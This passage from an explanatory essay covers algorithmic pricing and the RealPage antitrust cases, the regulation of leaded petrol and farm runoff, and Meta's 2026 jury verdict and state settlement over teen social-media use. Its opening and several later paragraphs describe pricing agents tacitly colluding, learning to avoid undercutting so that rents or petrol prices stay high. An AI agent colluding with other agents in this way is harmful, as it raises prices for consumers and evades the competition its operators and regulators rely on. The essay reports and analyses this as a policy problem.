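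Real companies, though, would probably not all use the same model with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that earlier studies mostly tested identical or nearly identical agents, and that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than another. In the village, if one station's program were less patient, with a δ of 0.4, it would gain more by undercutting than by keeping the high price, and the high price would collapse.

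### What RealPage's customers pooled

The American landlords who used software from RealPage, a Texas company, differed from the German petrol stations because the software drew on their competitors' private records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) lists rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts among these records. RealPage collected much of this data from the programs that landlords used to run their buildings, and used it to recommend rents to other landlords.

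Suppose a landlord has 20 empty flats and is considering a discount. Normally the landlord would worry that the building across the street might offer one first. But if the landlord's software has renewal data showing that the other building is nearly full, it can recommend holding out for a higher rent.

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January. They alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage and to use its software to align their prices. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew what the product was for, and spoke of a rising tide that raises all ships. The software had special rules that tended to push rents up, and landlords discussed pricing strategies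 at RealPage's user meetings. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the Oregon Attorney General's *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move* (2026) says RealPage pushed them to accept recommendations automatically.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026. Newsday reported that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The main terms are:

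- When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own data and public data but, with narrow exceptions, no competitor's private data.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to override a recommendation, and must choose their own settings for accepting one automatically.
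- If the software limits how far a rent can fall, it must limit rises by the same amount.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend.

The lawsuit was about agreements, but most of these terms govern how the product is built. A law designed for misuse therefore led to something close to design regulation, but only because the lawsuit could allege a conspiracy.

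Renters brought their own claims, and Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that 41 property companies will pay $359.9 million to settle them. The companies deny breaking the law, and the case against RealPage continues. The settlements cover millions of renters. If three million shared the money equally, each would get about $120 before legal fees, which is too little to justify an individual lawsuit but enough to make a group claim worthwhile.

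The $359.9 million is a settlement amount and a poor measure of how much rents rose. Estimating the overcharge requires working out what rents would have been without the software. A comparison with buildings that never used it could understate the harm, because their owners may have charged more once their competitors did. An experiment on a few thousand Facebook users can miss an effect on everyone for the same reason. Expressing a harm in dollars makes it easier to compensate, but doesn't establish what would have happened otherwise.

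### How much agreement is enough?

American courts are still deciding what landlords and hotels must have done to count as conspirators. The courts often picture a wheel, with the software supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. This kind of conspiracy requires a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers themselves, as well as the supplier's separate contract with each customer.

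Two appeals courts have reached different results in cases about the same hotel software. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about hotels in Las Vegas, while in July 2026 the Third Circuit revived one about casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the difference to the facts alleged, above all that the Atlantic City hotels supplied current, private data that shaped the rates the software recommended to their competitors. The hotels allegedly accepted about 90% of the recommended rates, and rates rose while occupancy fell. The Third Circuit thought these allegations could support an inference of agreement, but stressed that using a pricing algorithm is not unlawful in itself.

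The Justice Department goes further, maintaining that businesses can collude simply by choosing to adopt such a tool, even without a backroom deal or direct contact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. The states' case against RealPage survived an attempt to have it thrown out in October 2026, so a trial may yet test that view.

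All of these cases depend on shared private data, which takes the place of a secret meeting between competitors. Without it, the law has very little basis for finding an agreement. Clark and Ershov say that a company that independently adopts pricing software would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions, even if the result is tacit collusion. The RealPage settlement has the same limit. If every landlord in a city used the revised software, with only their own records and public listings, the programs could in principle still learn to avoid undercutting each other, though it is uncertain whether they would. A city has far more than four landlords, and because most leases last a year, retaliation would be slower than between petrol stations.

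Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators examine the pricing rules themselves, since software, unlike a person, has rules that someone can inspect. An authority could run a program in a simulated market before release and flag it if it punished price cuts. But honest shops also match competitors' price cuts, and a ban on matching would protect high prices. A useful test would have to check where prices settle as well as how the program reacts to cuts. Inspecting the rules may also be hard. Calvano and colleagues could read every entry in their programs' tables but still found the strategies difficult to describe because they varied so much between runs.

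Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, proposed other changes in 2018 that could be made if the evidence of collusion grew stronger. Companies accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithm had not contributed to it, and the software's suppliers might share liability.

### From the agreement to the software

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitors' data "to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price or commercial term". The definition does not distinguish public data from private. But using such an algorithm is unlawful only if it is done "as part of a contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy", or if one party coerces another into adopting the recommended price.

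According to a California Assembly analysis, the original bill would have applied to people who should have known certain things about the algorithm they were using, a standard close to negligence. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) notes that legislators also dropped a ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' private data. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* questions whether what remains covers much that was previously legal. The law's main practical effect may be procedural, since a claimant no longer has to begin by alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. This makes conspirators easier to sue, but apart from the coercion rule, the law still requires a conspiracy.

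New York went further, though only for housing. Under its law, in force since December 2025, a landlord who "knowingly or recklessly" sets rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" has entered an unlawful agreement. This changes what counts as an agreement, so the state does not have to find a deal between landlords. It also does not have to trace one tenant's rent to one recommendation or estimate what the rent would otherwise have been. The law still requires fault, since the landlord must have been at least reckless. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) adds that landlords may still use software that relies on their own data, provided they don't share it.

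RealPage sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the attorney general from enforcing the rule against landlords. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated a recommended rent as commercial speech even though software generates it. A state may restrict such speech only if the law reasonably fits its aim. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), the judge found the fit too loose because the rule covered software "without regard to its use of public versus non-public data".

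The judge said the decision was close, and it is not final. A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The attorney general asked the judge in October to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request.

New Jersey's FAIR Act, signed in July 2026, may be safer from this objection because it is tied to competitors' nonpublic information and parallel pricing. From July 2027, a landlord will break the law simply by paying for the services of a "coordinator", as the Act defines one. Like New York's rule, this removes the need to find a conspiracy or prove what rents would have been, but tenants who want compensation will presumably still have to show that they overpaid.

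After the New York ruling, a law confined to private data is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge, but it would miss programs like those at the German petrol stations, which need only public prices. A law that also covered public data would reach them but would face the objection that has stopped New York for now. The ruling concerned price recommendations, however, and petrol software suppliers say that most of their customers let the programs set prices without human intervention. A state that regulated only such programs could argue that it was not restricting advice.

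## Leaded petrol and farm runoff: two earlier harms without a culprit

The laws on pricing software are too new to show whether they will lower rents, but two older harms have a longer record. For most of the twentieth century American cars burned leaded petrol, and some of the lead ended up in people's blood. Fertiliser still washes off Midwestern fields into the Mississippi, and every summer it helps to deplete the oxygen in part of the Gulf of Mexico. Both harms come from millions of small contributions by people who wanted to drive to work or grow maize. Their victims are also hard to identify, because a child's lead poisoning may come from old paint and a shrimper's poor catch may be due to an ordinary bad season. The United States has nevertheless removed nearly all the lead from its petrol, which shows that diffuse, unintended harm can be governed, but the runoff continues.

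### Lead at the refinery

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 as a cheap way to raise its octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early and allows more efficient engines. By the 1970s petrol accounted for about 90% of the lead in American air, according to *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled on the industry's main legal challenge. Millions of exhaust pipes emitted the lead, but all the petrol had passed through a few hundred refineries.

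The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore regulated refineries instead of drivers. It limited the average lead content of each refinery's petrol to 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975, falling to 0.6 grams in 1978, and expected this to cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon (EPA 1973). *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers 2003) explains that refineries reported their own lead use and that the agency could check their figures against the additive makers' sales.

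The agency postponed these limits until 1979 but became much stricter in the 1980s. It cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 at the start of 1986 (EPA, 1985). A ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles followed in 1996. By then, EPA (1996) reported, annual lead use had fallen from about 200,000 tons to less than 2,000.

The use of leaded petrol fell mainly because people replaced their old cars. Many new cars from 1975 onwards had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust and which lead destroys, so the EPA had also required the sale of unleaded petrol. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988. Much of the success therefore came from a rule that didn't depend on proof that lead in the air made people ill.

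The phase-out ran into trouble where it depended on large numbers of drivers. New cars had fuel inlets that fitted only unleaded nozzles, but in 1985 the EPA found that 16% of the vehicles needing unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was about seven cents a gallon cheaper. The agency didn't have to catch these drivers, because once refineries had cut the lead in leaded petrol by 90%, a car running on it emitted far less lead.

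A trading scheme caused a similar problem. Refineries that used less lead than the limit could sell their unused allowance to others, and so could service stations that diluted leaded petrol with alcohol. Within about a year, the number of these blenders reporting trades doubled to 600. Their reports were full of errors, and Newell and Rogers say that the extra work significantly slowed enforcement.

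### Acting before the dispute was settled

The lead industry denied that petrol was the problem. It argued that lead did harm only at the very high levels found in poisoning cases, that the body could excrete smaller amounts, and that children got most of their lead from paint, according to *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*. The EPA had commissioned a scientific assessment from the National Research Council, but several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the agency did not rely on the report, while the industry used it in publicity.

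Some of the industry's objections had substance. Most people took in more lead from food than from air, and paint was the main cause of severe poisoning in young children. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell which source it came from. Everyone breathed air with lead in it, so scientists had no valid control group, and they could not ethically give people lead to test its effects. A sick child's parents could not have proved that petrol caused the illness, let alone petrol from a particular refinery.

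Makers of lead additives and refiners sued the EPA and initially won before an appeals court panel. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarises the panel's ruling, which required the EPA to show that car emissions added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard. In 1976 the full court reversed the decision by five votes to four. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the majority reasoned that people can be in danger before they are harmed. The agency could not act on a hunch, but it did not need "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

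The industry had also argued that leaded petrol could be regulated only if it was dangerous by itself. The court responded with the example of a person who has 30 micrograms of lead in every 100 grams of blood from food and another 30 from the air. Either amount alone would be tolerable, but 60 is a definite threat to health. A regulator who had to judge each source in isolation could never act on either. By the same reasoning, a feed that takes 20 minutes of sleep from a teenager could matter because homework and an early school bus have already taken an hour.

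The judges observed that the industry had for years refused to accept the developing evidence. But the EPA did not have to decide whether the industry was sincere or acting in bad faith, because the agency's power to act depended on the danger, not on anyone's conduct.

### What happened to people's blood

Some of the best evidence arrived after the agency had acted. A national health survey took blood samples between 1976 and 1980. *Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population*, from the federal public health agency CDC, reports that average lead levels fell by 37% during the survey, as the amount of lead used in petrol fell.

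The next survey began in 1988. Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994), in *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States*, compared its first three years with the whole of the earlier survey and found that the average blood lead level had dropped 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. According to CDC's *Blood Lead Levels*, the share of children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms per decilitre, a level that can affect cognitive development, fell from 88.2% to 8.9% between the two surveys.

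Solder in food and drink cans was also a source of lead. The share of American cans made with lead solder fell from 47% in 1980 to 0.9% in 1990. Pirkle and colleagues concluded that this change and the removal of lead from petrol were together most likely the major cause of the fall in blood lead levels. The surveys could not show exactly how much each contributed, but by then the policy did not depend on knowing that.

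About 1.7 million young children still had 10 micrograms or more of lead per decilitre of blood. The share was 35% among poor Black children in central cities and 5% among better-off white children living elsewhere. Much of the remaining lead was in old paint, soil and dust, and Americans were still living in nearly 21 million homes built before 1940, when lead paint was common. This lead would have to be removed house by house. Pirkle and colleagues expected these sources to be harder to remove than the lead in petrol and cans.

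### Pipes and fields

Most farm runoff falls outside the permit requirement of the Clean Water Act of 1972. The Act requires a permit from anyone who discharges pollutants into protected waters from a *point source*, meaning a distinct outlet such as a pipe or ditch, and the permit limits what may come out. This covers factories and sewage works, and Congress included large livestock operations. Rain that washes fertiliser off a field usually has no single outlet, and Congress later explicitly exempted farm stormwater and irrigation water.

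Factories and sewage works release much less pollution than they did in 1972. Many sewage works still discharge a good deal of phosphorus, but regulators can at least identify which ones. Illinois tracks 211 large municipal treatment plants, and 104 of them average no more than one milligram of phosphorus per litre of outflow, according to slides from the Hypoxia Task Force (2026), in which federal agencies, tribes and 12 states coordinate work on the Gulf.

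The states mostly use persuasion and subsidies with farmers. Illinois offers cheaper crop insurance to those who plant cover crops, which hold soil and nutrients in place between harvests. Indiana tests soil to show farmers how much fertiliser they need. It has sampled about 83,500 acres on 814 farms. Most participants said they had never had their soil tested before, so they could hardly have known how much they were adding to the river.

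The task force aimed to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching the Gulf by 20% by 2025. EPA's *Task Force Reports Progress Toward Pollution Reduction Goals for Gulf of America* (2026) puts nitrogen 28% below the baseline but phosphorus 13% above it. The agency partly blames phosphorus that built up in soils and riverbeds over many years and is still leaking out. Prairie Rivers Network (2026), an Illinois campaign group, objects that the agency is assuming farms have already cut what they add. It adds that the figures are adjusted for river flow, so they show the trend on land better than the amount that reaches the sea.

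In the Gulf, the nutrients feed algae, which die and use up the oxygen near the seabed as they decompose. Fish and shrimp leave, and animals that can't move may die. The task force aims to shrink this "dead zone" to a five-year average of less than 1,900 square miles by 2035. In July 2026, NOAA (2026), the US ocean agency, reported a zone of 1,332 square miles, the second smallest in 40 years of measurement. But a tropical storm had mixed oxygen into the water just before the survey, and the survey did not capture the zone's full extent.

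Even with that reading, the five-year average was 3,745 square miles, almost twice the target. If the survey had found the 7,027 square miles that NOAA forecast in June, the average would have been about 4,880. In WWNO's *This summer’s ‘dead zone’ in the Gulf will be larger than average* (2026), Doug Daigle, who coordinates a group of Louisiana researchers and agencies, warns against reading much into any one year. Dry weather shrinks the zone, but rain later flushes out many of the nutrients left on the land.

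The fall in nitrogen suggests that voluntary measures may have had some effect, but Prairie Rivers Network sees no lasting decline in the dead zone since the first action plan in 2001.

### Diffuse effects and diffuse sources

A harm has *diffuse effects* when it is spread thinly over many people. It has *diffuse sources* when many separate people or places produce it and there is no common point where someone can stop it. Leaded petrol had diffuse effects, which made individual injuries almost impossible to trace, but the EPA could cut the lead at the refinery without tracing them. Farm runoff has diffuse sources, and there is no point between the fields and the river where a regulator could do the same.

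A small number of companies make most fertiliser, but limiting their output would affect careful farmers along with careless ones, and would miss manure altogether. Crops need fertiliser, and the damage depends on how much of it farmers spread, where and when. Leaded petrol, by contrast, caused pollution in every car that burned it. A chokepoint is therefore most useful when the harm depends little on how each customer uses the product.

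Politics matters too. Many Midwestern fields drain through buried pipes, which Congress could have treated as point sources, as it did large livestock operations, but it exempted them. Without the exemption, regulators would still have had an enormous number of farms to inspect.

People who argue that diffuse harms escape policy often treat these two kinds of diffuseness as one. A feed has diffuse effects, but one company controls its ranking, which makes it look more like leaded petrol. It also partly resembles fertiliser, because some of the damage may depend on how users, publishers and political parties respond.

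### Where lead is a poor guide

Lead is much easier to measure than the effects of feeds and chatbots. The EPA could limit the grams of lead in a gallon of petrol, and doctors could measure the micrograms in a patient's blood. Researchers can measure minutes on a feed just as precisely, but they usually have to ask people how hostile they feel, and nobody has established what level of hostility is dangerous. Feeds also have no obvious equivalent of the limit of 0.1 grams per gallon. A regulator could cap the weight that a ranking gives to comments, but the company might promote much the same posts by predicting something else, such as how long people will look at them. A chatbot company can count how often its model sides with each person in the same quarrel, but that count reveals little about the effect on users.

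Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a feed or chatbot, which they could not do with lead, so the evidence is better in that respect. However, these experiments may miss effects on society as a whole.

Lead also had substitutes. Refiners raised petrol's octane by changing their processes and using other additives, so most drivers could carry on as before. A platform that changes its ranking, however, gives its users a noticeably different product. The experiments by Stray and colleagues are encouraging, since less divisive rankings barely changed how long people spent on the platforms, though users liked them slightly less.

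A substitute can also cause damage. MTBE, one of the additives that replaced lead in petrol, reduced smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater (McGarity, *MTBE*, 2004). Facebook's 2018 ranking was also a substitute, meant partly to correct an overemphasis on time spent.

The hardest difference from lead to overcome, at least in the United States, is that software's output may be protected as speech. A federal judge has halted New York's rule on software that recommends rents, and political posts have stronger protection than commercial advice. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice and arrangement of posts under its own standards as expression, but did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users do. The law on chatbots' replies is also unsettled.

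Under free-speech law, governments may not have the latitude that the EPA had in 1976. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law banning the sale of violent video games to children, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. The studies the state relied on had found only correlations, and the court held that the state bore the risk of the uncertainty.

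## Meta in American courts in 2026: a jury verdict and a settlement with the states

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had helped to make one young woman ill, and that their owners, Meta and Google, had been negligent. Whether the apps had contributed to one person's illness was a narrower question about harm than the one in the video game case. In August, Meta settled with 47 states whose claims did not depend on proving that any particular teenager had become ill.

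### Suing over the scroll instead of the posts

Court papers identify the woman, now 20, only as K.G.M., though people at the trial called her Kaley. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). She testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Her case was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth.

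Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. If Kaley had sued over posts that made her feel ugly, a judge would probably have dismissed the case. Her lawyers instead based the case on features the companies had built themselves, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters.

A federal appeals court had accepted this kind of claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned a Snapchat filter that showed the user's speed. Three young men died in a car that had been going more than 100 miles an hour, and one of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Snap could have removed the filter without altering anything its users posted.

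A feed is harder to separate from its contents. Nobody would keep scrolling through blank posts, so a company can argue that any harm must come from the posts. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the defendants objected repeatedly during Kaley's trial that questions were straying into content.

Judges have also differed on which design claims can proceed. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, ruled in November 2023 that Section 230 barred claims about infinite scroll and the lack of default time limits or a block on nighttime use. She allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls. Kaley sued in state court, where Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed the jury to consider infinite scroll.

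### What the jurors heard

The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a *substantial factor* in Kaley's harm. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds that conduct does not count if the same harm would have occurred without it. Jurors therefore still have to consider what would have happened otherwise, but they can use their judgement and do not need evidence from a control group.

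Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she withdrew from friends and family. Her lawyers showed the jury a Meta document that said the company had to bring people in "as tweens" to win with teenagers. According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

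The companies pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home. They stressed that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems, and said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked the jury why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. His argument depends on engagement being a good proxy for what people value. Kaley claimed that it stops being one when use becomes compulsive, because the person who most wants to stop may also be the one who returns most often.

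After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of each and Google for 30%. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) reports votes of 10 to 2 on negligence and harm and 9 to 3 on the damages, and a California civil verdict requires only nine votes.

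Meta's share is $4.2 million. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, put the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so it took in $4.2 million about every 11 minutes. The verdict matters more as a guide to other cases than as a financial penalty.

In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and both companies appealed in July. Meta says teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". According to WTOP News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict that faulted them* (2026), one of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it is not a social media platform.

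### Malice without a wish to harm

The jury awarded punitive damages because it found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud" (CPR News, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). Under California's civil code, malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, so the jury could find malice without finding that the companies set out to hurt children. Such disregard is closest to recklessness, which falls between intent and accident.

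The finding therefore counts against the "no wrongdoer" step, because a court can punish both companies for knowingly accepting the risk even if they would have preferred the children to be healthy.

California also requires clear and convincing evidence, and the conscious disregard must be that of an officer, director or managing agent. In the case of Facebook's 2018 ranking change, a researcher's memo would not have met that requirement by itself, because it did not show what senior managers knew. In Los Angeles, Kaley's lawyers could question Zuckerberg in person about the company's documents.

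A verdict from one divided jury, now under appeal, doesn't establish what Meta's executives knew. The "tweens" document shows that the company wanted young users, not that it knew they would become ill. The plaintiff's lawyers argued that other documents showed top officials knew of the harm.

The finding also came very late. Kaley's lawyers persuaded the jury about the companies' state of mind some 14 years after she first used YouTube, and only after a court process had given them access to internal records. An AI company, by contrast, can close an account when it discovers that the user wants a weapon.

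Liability that depends on knowledge can also discourage companies from studying whether their products cause harm. Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe an internal Meta experiment, begun in 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta buried the result, while Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. Running the experiment created evidence that the plaintiffs could show a jury.

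### From a million users to one

Suppose a million teenagers use an app, and 10% of them, or 100,000, would become depressed even without it. Suppose the app multiplies that risk by 1.2. Epidemiologists call this multiplier the *relative risk*, or RR. Then 120,000 become depressed, 20,000 more than without the app.

Nobody can tell by looking at the patients which 20,000 they are. If a depressed user is picked at random, the simple estimate of the chance that the app was responsible is:

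(RR − 1) / RR = 0.2 / 1.2 = 1/6

A civil claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which on this formula requires an RR above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court, applying California law, used that threshold against families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. Under the same test, all 120,000 depressed users would lose, even though the app had made 20,000 of them ill.

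The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in the late 1980s that the formula can understate causation, in part because it doesn't account for timing. Suppose that 30,000 of the people who would have become depressed by 18 anyway did so at 14 because of the app. A count at 18 misses the app's effect on them. If they are added to the 20,000 extra cases, the app contributed to 50,000 of the 120,000, or about 42%.

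The app may also protect some people. If it prevented 10,000 cases, perhaps by connecting lonely teenagers, and caused 30,000, the total would still be 120,000, but the app would have caused one in four of them.

An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. In the following example, the totals are the same as before, but all the extra cases occur among 100,000 especially vulnerable users.

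| Users | Depressed without the app | Depressed with the app | Chance that the app caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 vulnerable | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 in 3 |
| 900,000 others | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 |

A claimant who could prove that she belonged to the vulnerable group would pass the "more likely than not" test, and evidence about her own life can roughly serve that purpose in court. Kaley's compulsive checking of likes suggests that she differed from the average user. But the abuse at home suggests that her risk of depression was already high for other reasons. No study gives the relative risk for someone with her history, so the jurors had to weigh these facts without a number.

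The "substantial factor" test makes that easier, because several causes can each be substantial. The appeals court in the leaded petrol case reasoned similarly about lead from food and lead from air. But under a permissive test, a jury can also hold a company responsible when its product made no difference, and we can't tell from the verdict alone whether that happened here.

### What the research shows about teenagers

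The largest experiment on leaving social media studied adults. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2025) covers roughly 35,000 Americans before the 2020 election. The researchers paid some people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who stayed off for only one week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week group improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

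These averages are small, but even one of them could mean many extra cases across a population. To repeat the earlier arithmetic, suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that using an app worsens everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations, and that depression means passing a point on the scale that 10% of people would pass anyway. About 11.1% of users would then pass it, which is 11,000 extra cases per million. Yet the RR is only 1.11, so the chance that the app caused any one user's depression is about one in ten.

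For teenagers, most of the evidence comes from surveys that follow the same people over time, and their results conflict. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), Jason Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children from age 9 or 10. When children's social media use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Symptoms did not predict a later rise in use, which counts against the explanation that unhappy children spend more time online.

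A University of Manchester team, writing in the *Journal of Public Health*, followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. It found no evidence that heavier social media use led to more symptoms of anxiety or depression later. The American children were younger at the start, which might explain some of the difference. Both teams relied on children's own reports of their use, and neither could rule out that something else, such as trouble at home, changed at the same time.

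The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, though they accepted that it can harm some adolescents. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks the harm is large, argues that studies of individuals miss much of it. For example, a girl who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay may become lonelier, even if all of them would be happier without it.

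Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin tested something closer to this in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges on different dates between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare whole campuses that had it with campuses that did not yet. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, probably because they compared themselves unfavourably with others.

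The early Facebook had no infinite scroll or autoplay, and for nearly all of that period it had no news feed. This is a problem for both sides in court, because the study supports the claim that a social network can make people unhappy but suggests that it can do so without the features in Kaley's lawsuit. The right comparison for a design claim is between Instagram with and without those features, but most research compares more use with less. The evidence for general causation is therefore reasonable for some young people but much weaker for any single feature.

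### A claim that needs no patient

The states could avoid most of this argument. Consumer protection laws forbid unfair and deceptive business practices, and a state can usually enforce them without proving that a particular customer believed a false statement and was harmed as a result. The states alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to ensnare young people and had misled the public about the risks. They also alleged that it had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which a federal privacy law prohibits.

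A deception claim gives a court something more definite to judge than a diffuse harm. Millions of teenagers may each have been affected a little, but an executive made a particular statement on a particular day, and the court can compare it with what the company's researchers had found. However, a company could avoid such a claim by being honest. If Meta had announced that its feed was hard to put down and might worsen some teenagers' moods, it could have kept the feed unchanged.

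The unfairness claim covers the design itself, but it requires more argument about harm. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' case before trial. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, she found factual disputes about both the alleged deception and the allegedly harmful design.

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August with the claims of four states. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even at the expense of their well-being. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying on 25 August and defended the company's record. Meta settled with the states the next day, before Zuckerberg could testify.

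Meta had a strong reason to settle, because the law bases penalties on the number of violations instead of injuries. It told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible. New Mexico's separate lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal shows how such totals arise. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) explains that the jury counted more than 43 million violations, based on the size of the audience for each misleading statement. The maximum of $5,000 per violation could justify a penalty of more than $219 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion in October. Meta had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion and argued that the state had not proved that anyone was misled.

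That case concerned data rather than mental health, but the method is the same. It removes the need to show what would have happened otherwise, but it also removes much of the connection between the size of the penalty and the size of the harm.

### What Meta agreed to

Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement into force on 26 August 2026 as a *consent judgment*, an agreement that a court can enforce. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) examines its text. Meta guarantees the states $12.19 billion over ten years, or about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue each year. It may have to pay another $5.02 billion, depending on its rivals. Meta's figure of $18 billion appears to include a separate settlement with Texas.

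The main changes apply to users under 18:

- Facebook and Instagram stop after a combined two hours a day unless a parent extends the limit.
- Both apps close between midnight and 6 a.m., though messages remain available.
- Notifications stop between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and most of them during school hours.
- Teenagers cannot see like counts by default or apply filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
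- Meta must offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows, and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off.
- An independent auditor checks compliance and reports to the states.

Meta denies all the allegations. By its terms, the agreement sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions, and teenagers cannot sue under it if their limits fail. It also leaves individuals and school districts free to pursue their own claims.

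Some of these terms may go further than a court would have ordered. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred private design claims over the lack of time limits and night blocks. The states obtained both by settling, without testing whether a judge could impose them.

### The same four hours under the new rules

If the person who opened a feed at eight in the evening and put the phone down at midnight were 15, she would see a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use, then longer pauses at nine and half past nine. The feed would stop at ten. Meta would not need to find anything wrong with the cooking videos or ask what she had meant to do that evening. If she had been enjoying herself harmlessly, a parent could extend the limit.

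She might still be on Instagram at midnight, because messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. The 22-minute threshold is meant to separate television-like viewing from short clips. Meta isn't allowed to steer her towards messages or long videos when she reaches the limit. None of these rules would apply to a user of 18 or over.

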